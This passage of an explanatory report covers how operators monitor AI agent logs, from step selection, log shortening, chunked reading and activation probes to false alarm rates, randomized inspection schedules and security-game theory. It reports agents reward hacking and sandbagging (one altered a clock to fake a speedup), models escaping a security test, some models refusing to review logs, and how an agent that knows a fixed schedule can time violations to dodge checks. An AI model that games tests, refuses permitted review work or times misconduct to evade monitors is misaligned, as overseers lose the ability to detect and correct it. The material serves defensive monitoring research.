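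recall − false positive rate − 0.1 × (tokens used / tokens used at the start)

Under this formula, halving the starting token use is worth as much as five percentage points of recall.

The table shows the results on 149 new runs of workplace tasks, 81 of them unsafe.

| Actions checked | Recall | False positive rate | Checks per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
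| Starting rule | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Refined rules | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The refined gate cut token use by 69 per cent but caught seven fewer unsafe runs. The starting rule did much worse, even though it selected about four fifths of all actions. The skipped actions can hardly explain all of that loss, so the checker's starting instructions were probably poor too.

The lower false positive rate is uncertain. The system wrongly flagged four of 68 safe runs, but it had wrongly flagged eight of 33 on an earlier validation set. When calculating recall, the researchers also counted runs that Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused to read as flagged, and most of those runs were harmful.

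### Shortening the log

Another approach keeps every step but removes bulky or repeated text. Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents*, describe LiteTrajEval, a system built at Huawei that fits each log into 50,000 characters:

1. In advance, a language model examines tool outputs from past runs and writes rules for recognising warnings and errors.
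2. A program applies these rules to a new log and marks each step "ok", "warning" or "error".
3. It rewrites long outputs in more compact formats and replaces repeated text with a reference to the earlier copy.
4. If the log is still too long, it cuts the longest outputs, starting with steps marked "ok". Each step keeps a minimum length, which is greatest for errors.
5. A language model reads the shortened log once and reports where the run may have gone wrong.

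Suppose two "ok" steps have outputs of 9,000 and 5,000 characters, an "error" step has 4,000, and the log has room for 10,000. The program first cuts the longest output to 5,000 characters, then cuts both "ok" outputs evenly to 3,000, leaving the error message complete.

To decide what to keep within an output, the program scores each passage by

*λ* × relevance to the task − (1 − *λ*) × similarity to the closest passage already chosen

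This resembles the frame selectors that balance relevance against coverage. A larger *λ* favours relevance, and a smaller one avoids repetition.

Phan and colleagues compared LiteTrajEval with AgentRx, a system that calls a language model several times per log. Both used GPT-5-mini on 73 failed runs, 44 of general computer tasks and 29 of customer service.

| Method | Problem reported, computer tasks | Problem reported, customer service | Total cost |
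|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRx | 43 of 44 | 25 of 29 | $2.46 |
| LiteTrajEval | 43 of 44 | 26 of 29 | $0.42 |
| Warning and error marks only | 25 of 44 | 9 of 29 | No model calls |

LiteTrajEval also located the failures more accurately. In the computer tasks, in runs where it reported a problem, it came within three steps of 83 per cent of the failures that people had marked, compared with 45 per cent for AgentRx.

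Every run in the test was a failure, so a system that reported a problem in every log would have scored 100 per cent, and the results don't measure false alarms. The customer service logs averaged only about 36,000 characters, so many of them needed no cutting. The test also covered failed tasks rather than misconduct, which an agent can commit while completing its task perfectly.

Because LiteTrajEval mainly cuts tool outputs, it would probably keep a harmful command. But if no rule had marked a stop notice in a tool's output as a warning, the program could remove that notice.

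### Reading in chunks

A monitor can also read the full text in pieces. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, divides each log into chunks and repeats the first five messages in every chunk, so the monitor always has the task description. The monitor gives a score from 0 to 10 and a reason for it.

If a monitor reads a 1,000-step log in chunks of 50 new steps, and each chunk after the first also repeats the log's first five steps, it reads 1,095 steps in total. If it instead reread the log from the start every 50 steps, it would read 10,500.

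Splitting a log into chunks makes it harder to connect distant steps. Two steps chosen at random from this log have about a 5 per cent chance of falling in the same chunk. False alarms can also accumulate, as they do when a video system takes the maximum of many frame scores. A monitor that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless chunks will flag about 18 per cent of harmless 20-chunk logs if its errors are independent and one flagged chunk is enough to flag the log.

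METR tested this method on MALT, a collection of agent logs that people had labelled for two main kinds of misconduct. Reward hacking means getting a good score by cheating the scoring method, and sandbagging means deliberately doing worse than one could. At a 5 per cent false positive rate, METR's best monitors caught 87 per cent of the reward hacking and 78 per cent of the sandbagging.

Some of the missed cases were obvious. In one run, the agent had to make a program faster but instead altered the clock to show a thousandth of the real running time. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored the run 0 and stated that the agent had not tampered with the timers. This was a recognition miss, so selecting different steps would not have prevented it.

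To connect distant chunks, a monitor could summarise each one and have another model read all the summaries. That works only if the summaries keep the relevant details. If each summary has an 80 per cent chance of keeping a relevant detail, independently of the others, two details from different chunks will both survive 64 per cent of the time.

A summary can also repeat the agent's own account of its actions. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR used AI agents to investigate about 1,300 logs, some of them millions of tokens long. The analysis cost about $400,000 in model fees. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) recounts METR's warning that one of the agents reading the logs, GPT-5.6 Sol, often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent in the log.

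### Accuracy on longer logs

Splitting a log is more useful if the monitor reads long texts less accurately than short ones, which varies by model. In the test from *The Oversight Gap* mentioned earlier, seven models judged artificial sessions of 2 to 64 turns. For each session, the model received two versions that differed only in another customer's private data, and it had to block the session if the assistant's stated answer also differed.

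Average accuracy across the seven models fell smoothly as sessions grew longer, but no single model followed that pattern. Mistral Small 24B and Qwen-2.5-72B lost up to 39 percentage points, while the other five stayed level or improved by up to nine points.

This test is easier than most monitoring because the models knew which value to compare. It also used older models, and 64 turns is short for an agent log. Ben-Levi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sam Martin and Fabien Roger in which monitors became less accurate as the harmless text around a dangerous action grew. An operator therefore needs to test its monitor on logs as long as those the monitor will read.

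### Activation probes

An activation probe, like the one in SafeLens, is a classifier that reads a model's internal signals instead of its text. As a language model processes each token, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations. To build a probe, a developer records the activations from runs labelled harmful or harmless, then fits a weight to each number. In the simplest kind, the score is

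1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*w*·*h* + *b*)</sup>)

where *h* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights, *w*·*h* is the sum of each activation times its weight, and *b* is a constant. The result lies between 0 and 1.

The agent's model already computes the activations that a probe reads, so the probe adds very little computation. A model with 70 billion parameters performs roughly 140 billion arithmetic operations per token, and a probe that reads 8,000 activations adds about 16,000. The probe can therefore score every token of every step. Because the activations depend on earlier text, the probe can in principle detect harm that depends on an earlier instruction, provided the activations still encode that instruction.

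However, using a probe requires access to the model's internals, which most customers of commercial models do not have. The operator also has to combine thousands of token scores into one verdict, which raises the same problems as pooling frame scores. And a probe gives a score without a reason, so someone still has to find out what happened. One solution is to use the probe as the first stage of a cascade, as SafeLens does for video.

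Researchers have studied probes for several years. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) cites 2023 work by Azaria and Mitchell, who trained small classifiers on activations to detect a model's false statements. It also reports that probes by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) detected deceptive behaviour, often more accurately than methods without access to the model's internals. One variant adds a follow-up question to the text and reads the activations as the model processes it.

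*hacktrace* (2026) tested detectors of this kind on reward hacking in code. At a 1 per cent false positive rate, one detector caught 92 per cent of the reward hacking overall, but only 71 per cent on tasks where the model could edit the tests that graded it. An operator who knew only the overall figure would overestimate the protection on those tasks.

On tasks where the model could not edit the tests, the learned detectors separated cheating from honest but wrong solutions with an AUC of 0.993 to 0.996. A much simpler classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.981. Most of the evidence was therefore in the text, and an operator without access to activations could have detected this kind of cheating almost as well.

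### What the first stage loses

Ben-Levi and colleagues measured how often the extractor selected the step that contained the attack, using 974 harmful runs in which that step was labeled.

| Extractor | Attack step selected, no hints | Attack step selected, with hints |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 64.9% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 66.6% | 90.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 77.6% | 92.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.7% | 98.6% |
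| GPT-5.4-mini | 93.3% | 97.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | 93.6% | 96.9% |

Without hints, the two weakest extractors dropped the attack step in about a third of runs, making them a major source of misses. If the evaluator needs that step, no improvement to the evaluator could raise recall above about 65 or 67 per cent.

With the stronger models, most misses happen after the attack step has been selected. With hints, Qwen3.6-Flash selected that step in 96.9 per cent of runs, but the whole system caught only 51.8 per cent. The evaluator therefore received the main evidence in most of the runs it missed.

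With the rule gate, the misses were split more evenly between skipped actions and lenient judgments. Checking every action caught ten unsafe runs that the gated system missed, although the gated system caught three others. In five of the ten, the gate had skipped the action that showed the run was unsafe. These actions were a software upgrade, a call that did not match the gate's keywords, a final report, and two clicks in a web browser. The log recorded each click by an element number, so the gate could not identify what the agent had clicked. In the other five runs, the language model checked the relevant actions but judged them too leniently.

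These tests favour selection because someone could usually point to a particular harmful action. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, includes misconduct that is much more spread out. In one task, two AI judges agreed on 41 cases of reward hacking, and all 41 depended on the course of the run rather than anything directly visible in the code. The steps the judges cited covered a median of 52 per cent of the run. Across the tasks, reward hacking was more common in runs where the agent had marked more experiments as worth keeping. A single such experiment can look normal, so an extractor that forwarded only ten of them might lose the pattern.

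An operator can check its first stage by collecting known violations, labelling the steps needed to recognise each one, and counting how often all of those steps reach the second stage. If the evidence is spread across several steps, counting every run in which at least one of them gets through would overstate how well the first stage works.

### False alarms when violations are rare

Hall and Thompson reran METR's tests with several models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At a 5 per cent false positive rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80 per cent of the sandbagging. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to review the logs. *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, an OpenTools news report on the study, reports that GPT-5 caught 98 per cent of the reward hacking.

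The following table applies these rates to 100,000 runs.

| Share of runs with a violation | Violations caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,800 | 4,500 | 69% |
| 2% | 1,960 | 4,900 | 29% |
| 0.1% | 98 | 4,995 | 2% |

OpenTools reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. With 98 per cent recall and a 5 per cent false positive rate, that ratio would mean about 3.3 per cent of runs contained a violation.

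Real rates can be much lower. The 2 per cent row is close to the rate of severe cases that Zhang reports for each of two behaviours in real coding sessions. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), which describes a model for office work, reports an audit of 4,352 runs that confirmed only four cases of reward hacking, or about 0.09 per cent. All four came from the same task. The audit counted only cases in which a specific action could be linked to manipulation of the score, so the true number may be higher.

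If a person needs 15 minutes to review each flag, the flags in the 0.1 per cent row would take about 1,270 hours to review, or 13 hours for each violation found. For half of the flags to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1 per cent. A rate that low is hard to measure, because a monitor that achieved it would wrongly flag only about one of the 1,014 logs in MALT that people reviewed and confirmed as harmless.

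As in a video cascade, a second check can remove many of the false alarms. If it wrongly upheld 5 per cent of them and caught 90 per cent of the real violations, the 0.1 per cent row would fall to about 250 false alarms and 88 violations. However, the harmless runs that reach the second check would be harder to judge than most.

The 98 per cent figure may also be too high for ordinary use. MALT contains only 103 natural examples of reward hacking, which METR found partly by looking for unusual scores and words such as "cheating" and "hack". Any examples that METR's search missed are not in the test, and a monitor may find them harder to catch too. The sandbagging examples mostly came from models instructed to sabotage their tasks, and METR warns that such examples are often obvious.

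A monitor in *BenchShield* (2026) did far worse. The monitor, a language model, read the task, the agent's log and the reported outcome for 40 runs, some of which involved reward hacking. By majority vote over three attempts, it missed 65 per cent of the reward hacking and wrongly flagged 62.5 per cent of the other runs, which is worse than chance.

*BenchShield* attributes this to missing evidence. The log shows what the agent attempted, but deciding whether the attempt affected the score can require the grading program's code and records from the computer that ran the test. MALT's labels count an attempt as misconduct whether or not it succeeds, so the log is more informative for applying them. For the cases in *BenchShield*, an operator would have to give the monitor other records, because selecting or summarising steps cannot supply what the log leaves out.

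Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are better suited to estimating how common misconduct is than to catching nearly every case. How reliable the estimate is depends on how common the misconduct is, because the operator has to subtract the false alarms. If the operator measures a 5 per cent false positive rate on 1,014 harmless logs, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, which alone makes the corrected estimate uncertain by about the same amount. The operator could still tell a violation rate of 10 per cent from one of 5 per cent, but could not reliably tell 2 per cent from 1 per cent. An estimate of 0.1 per cent would be meaningless unless people had reviewed the flags.

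## When the watched party can choose its timing

The detection rates so far assume that the timing of a violation is unrelated to the timing of the checks. That is reasonable for accidents and for people who know nothing about the monitor, but not when the person or agent being watched knows the schedule and can choose when to act.

If a monitor reads *k* random steps of an *n*-step log, each step has a *k/n* chance of being read. For 50 steps out of 1,000, the chance is 5 per cent, even if the agent knows how the monitor draws its sample. A fixed schedule of 50 steps also covers 5 per cent of the log, but it always skips the same 950 steps. If the agent knows the schedule and can limit its misconduct to those steps, the chance of catching it is zero.

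Tests on past violations can hide the fact that some agents time their violations to avoid the monitor. Suppose a monitor reads a fixed half of all steps, and there are 1,000 single-step violations, of which 900 are accidents and 100 come from agents that know the schedule. The monitor would read about 450 of the accidents and possibly none of the other 100. That would make its overall rate about 45 per cent, close enough to the expected 50 that the operator might not notice. A random half would include about 50 of the 100 deliberate violations.

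In *Attacking Automatic Video Analysis Algorithms*, Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017) found that predictable sampling made a commercial video service easy to mislead. Random sampling at the same rate worked better in their tests, though they used an equivalent experiment instead of changing the service itself.

### Random starts, blocks and independent draws

A monitor that reads 5 per cent of a 1,000-step log has several ways to give every step the same chance of being read. It can start at a random point and read every twentieth step from there. It can divide the log into blocks of 20 and read one random step from each. Or it can decide on each step separately, with a 5 per cent chance of reading it.

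| Method | Chance of reading one particular step | Chance of reading any of ten in a row | Steps read | What the operator must keep secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 5% | 50% | 50 | The starting point, for the whole run |
| One draw per block | 5% | 48% | 50 | Each draw, until its block ends |
| Independent draws | 5% | 40% | Usually 36 to 64 | Each draw, until its step is over |

Even spacing from a random start works best for catching accidental violations that last several steps, but the start is the only secret, so an agent that observes one check can predict the later ones. With independent draws, one check gives no information about the next, but the workload varies and long stretches may go unread. Drawing one random step from each block keeps nearly all the benefit of even spacing and limits the damage if the agent learns a single draw.

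With any of these methods, the operator needs a new draw for every run, because a random schedule reused for months becomes a fixed one. Software should make the draw, since people are poor at producing random sequences, as psychological research cited in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) shows. The airport's police had previously alternated their vehicle checkpoints, which can make a schedule predictable.

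### Inspection games

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what someone else decides, has included models of inspection since the Cold War. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, considered an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as seismic events under a treaty banning nuclear tests. Ordinary sampling theory takes the events as given, but Dresher allowed for the inspected country arranging them to make detection less likely. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, describe the same problem as a contest between a customs inspector and a smuggler.

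In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) explain how this problem differs from ordinary statistics. A statistician testing a hypothesis asks how likely the data would be if the hypothesis were true. In an inspection game, the other party can manipulate the data, so the inspector has to choose a method that works well against that party's best response.

Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, gives a full solution to a general version of Dresher's game. In the simplest case, the inspector has *k* inspections to spread over *n* periods, and the other party may violate the rules once. An inspection in the same period always reveals the violation. The violator can count the inspector's visits. If detection costs the violator nothing beyond the lost gain, the inspector's best rule is to inspect each period with a chance of

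inspections left / periods left

Suppose an inspector has three inspections to use over ten periods. The inspector visits in the first period with a chance of 3 in 10. The chance of a visit in the second period is then 2 in 9 if the first visit took place and 3 in 9 if it didn't. Under this rule, the violator's chance of success is at most 7 in 10, even if the violator keeps count of the visits.

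A penalty for detected violations changes the inspector's best rule. Suppose there are two periods and one inspection, and the penalty equals the gain from a successful violation. The inspector should then visit in the first period with probability one third instead of one half, because an unused inspection still discourages a violation in the second period. The violator's expected gain falls from one half to one third of the value of a successful violation.

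Von Stengel also allows for several violations with different rewards, and finds that the best probability of inspecting does not depend on how many violations have already succeeded. This is useful because an inspector, like the operator of an agent monitor, usually doesn't know what earlier inspections missed.

The inspector can also gain by publicly committing to a random strategy, to which the other party responds. Avenhaus and colleagues call this leadership. In von Stengel's model, the inspected party then obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain. An operator could therefore publish the rate at which it reads agent logs, provided it keeps each random selection secret and actually reads the logs selected.

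In the model, the inspector always recognises a violation, and one inspection in the right period is enough. Neither assumption holds for agent logs, because monitors are prone to recognition and context misses.

### Patrols and visible checks

Patrolling games also account for how long the violation lasts. Alpern, Morton and Papadaki (2011), in *Patrolling games*, consider a guard who moves between the rooms of a museum while a thief needs several uninterrupted minutes in one of them. Suppose ten rooms form a loop, the guard spends one minute in each, and the theft takes three minutes. A guard who starts in a random room and keeps walking round the loop has a 3 in 10 chance of interrupting the theft. No patrol can guarantee a better chance, because the guard can visit at most three of the ten rooms during the theft.

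This is the same result as the formula *d/D* for evenly spaced frames, but it holds even if the violator chooses when to act, as long as the random start stays secret.

*The Uniformed Patroller Game* (Alpern, Chleboun and Katsikas, 2019) studies a later version in which the guard wears a uniform, so the attacker can see whether the guard is present. In some of its models, this cut the share of attacks that the guard stopped by up to a factor of four. For an agent monitor, the equivalent of a uniform is any check that the agent can detect. A check that blocks an action cannot be hidden, but a monitor can read a copy of the log without affecting the run. An operator who uses visible checks therefore has good reason to add some that the agent cannot observe.

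### Inspecting in proportion to the stakes

Giving every step the same chance of being checked makes sense only if all violations matter equally. Suppose a violator can commit one of two acts, worth 10 and 2, and gains nothing if caught. The inspector can check only one of them. If the inspector checks the larger act with probability *p* and the smaller with probability 1 − *p*, the violator's expected gain is 10 × (1 − *p*) from the larger act and 2 × *p* from the smaller. The two are equal when *p* is 5/6.

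| Chance of checking the act worth 10 | Chance of checking the act worth 2 | Expected gain, larger act | Expected gain, smaller act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 1/6 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

If the inspector is equally likely to check either act, the violator can expect to gain 5 by choosing the larger one. If the inspector always checks the larger act, the violator can gain 2 from the smaller one. If the inspector checks the larger act 5/6 of the time and the smaller act 1/6 of the time, the violator can expect to gain 1.67 from either, and no other split lowers the most the violator can expect to gain.

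In this example the chances of inspection are proportional to the stakes, but that is not true in general. If there were a third act worth 1, the inspector should still check the first two with chances of 5/6 and 1/6 and never check the third, because even a certain gain of 1 is less than the 1.67 the violator can expect from either of the others. With two inspections instead of one, the best chances for the three acts would be about 94, 69 and 38 per cent, and the violator could expect to gain 0.63 from any of them.

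Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009), in *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games*, give a general method. Let *u* be what the violator gains from an act if nobody checks it, and *c* the result if somebody does, which may be negative. To hold the expected gain from that act down to a level *x*, the inspector has to check it with a chance of

(*u* − *x*) / (*u* − *c*)

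Their algorithm starts with the most tempting target and adds others in order of value. As it adds them, it raises the chance of checking each one so that all the included targets remain equally attractive, and it stops when it has used up the available inspections. Working with these chances avoids listing every possible assignment of guards, which soon becomes impractical because there are about 17 trillion ways to assign 10 guards to 100 targets.

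Models of this kind are called security games. In the usual form, the defender commits to a strategy and the attacker observes it before choosing a target (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011). Kiekintveld and colleagues conclude that a fixed policy hurts such a defender and a credible random one helps.

Los Angeles International Airport has used this approach since August 2007 to place vehicle checkpoints, and since November 2007 to assign dog patrols to its terminals. Pita and colleagues found that three dog units on a weighted random schedule did better than six units assigned to terminals with equal probability. On one Friday, the police's expected reward was 1.37 with the three weighted units and −1.47 with the six unweighted ones.

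However, Pita and colleagues calculated these rewards from the same risk estimates the software had used to set the schedule. The comparison shows how much weighting helps if the estimates are right, but gives little evidence of whether they are. The police also made several arrests at checkpoints the software had scheduled, but the study does not report how many they would have made without it.

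An operator can often estimate the stakes of an agent's step from its type, since a command that deletes data can do more damage than a file read. The operator may not know what an agent would gain from a violation, or whether "gain" is the right word, but the same calculation works with the harm to the operator. If the two acts would cause harm of 10 and 2, and a check prevents the harm, checking them with probabilities of 5/6 and 1/6 limits the expected harm to 1.67 whichever one the agent commits.

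The limit depends on accurate estimates of harm. If the act rated at 2 would actually cause a harm of 6, a 1/6 chance of checking it leaves an expected harm of 5, as much as the larger act would cause if both were equally likely to be checked. An operator should therefore give every type of step some chance of inspection, including those that seem harmless.

### Drawing the sample after the log is complete

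An operator can also wait until a run is over and then choose at random which steps to read. Nobody can predict the selection before the operator makes it. The monitor still reads 50 of 1,000 steps, so each step has a 5 per cent chance of being read, but the operator no longer has to keep a schedule secret while the agent works.

This protection works only if the log is complete and the agent cannot change it after the draw. The usual solution is to send each entry, as it occurs, to separate storage that the agent cannot edit. The draw must also take place on a system outside the agent's control.

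The disadvantage is delay. If a violation is equally likely at any point in a 1,000-step run, an average of about 500 steps pass before the draw. The operator can shorten the delay by closing the log in blocks of 20 steps and drawing one step from each block as soon as it closes. The chance of reading any particular step is still 5 per cent, but the average delay falls to about ten steps. The operator also doesn't need to keep the draw for a block secret, because it does not exist until the block is complete.

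The acceptable delay depends on how long the harm remains reversible. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes inspectors who want to detect a violation as early as possible from those who must detect it within a critical time. Nuclear inspectors have based such limits on the time needed to turn a material into weapon components. The limits range from seven days for metallic plutonium to a year for low-enriched uranium.

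An operator could similarly set limits for different kinds of agent action. If an agent copies a credential, a check within the hour may leave time to cancel the credential. Actions like the deletion at PocketOS need a check before they run, because sampling after the fact suits only actions the operator can still reverse.

### When deterrence works

Inspections can also prevent violations by discouraging them. If a violator keeps the gain even after detection, a violation does not pay when

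chance of detection × penalty > gain

If detection also cancels the gain, the right-hand side becomes (1 − chance of detection) × gain. If the chance of detecting a single bad step is 4 per cent, as in an earlier example, the penalty must exceed 25 times the gain, or 24 times if the violator also loses the gain. If the penalty is capped, the inspector's only option is to raise the chance of detection.

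An inspector needs more information to deter violations than to detect them. Avenhaus and Krieger note that an inspector can work out the fastest way to detect a violation from technical facts such as detection rates. Deterrence also depends on what the violator stands to gain and lose, which the inspector may have to guess, and on the violator's alternatives. In *Patrolling games*, Alpern and colleagues point out that a museum's guards only have to make robbing their museum less attractive than robbing another.

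It is unclear what counts as a penalty for an AI agent. An operator can end a session or withdraw the agent's access, and a developer can retrain the model. These measures limit further harm, but they deter violations only if the prospect of them changes what the agent does.

Recent evidence on this is limited and mixed. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) reports that frequent audits reduced rent-seeking (profiting without producing anything of value), but the models were very small, with 1 to 2 billion parameters, and the setting was artificial. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) found that deterrence could not replace prevention in a simulated society of agents. The agents' behaviour depended more on their prompts and assigned profiles than on the consequences of their actions. The study concludes that findings about deterring people should not be assumed to apply to language models.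 It recommends deterrence only for actions that no rule can block in advance and that leave reliable proof in a shared record.

Audits could affect a model in two ways. The model might take a possible penalty into account while it works, as a person would. Or developers might use audit results in training, so that violations earn less reward on average and become less common. The second process does not require the model to understand that anyone is watching. But it discourages only the violations that audits detect, so the model could end up committing more of the kinds they miss.

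An operator could test for deterrence by giving an agent the same tasks with different stated audit rates and comparing how often it breaks the rules. Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because mentioning audits might just remind the agent of the rules. Adding a test in which the prompt repeats the rules without mentioning audits would help separate the two effects. Without such evidence, an operator should assume that a monitor prevents only the violations it detects in time to stop.
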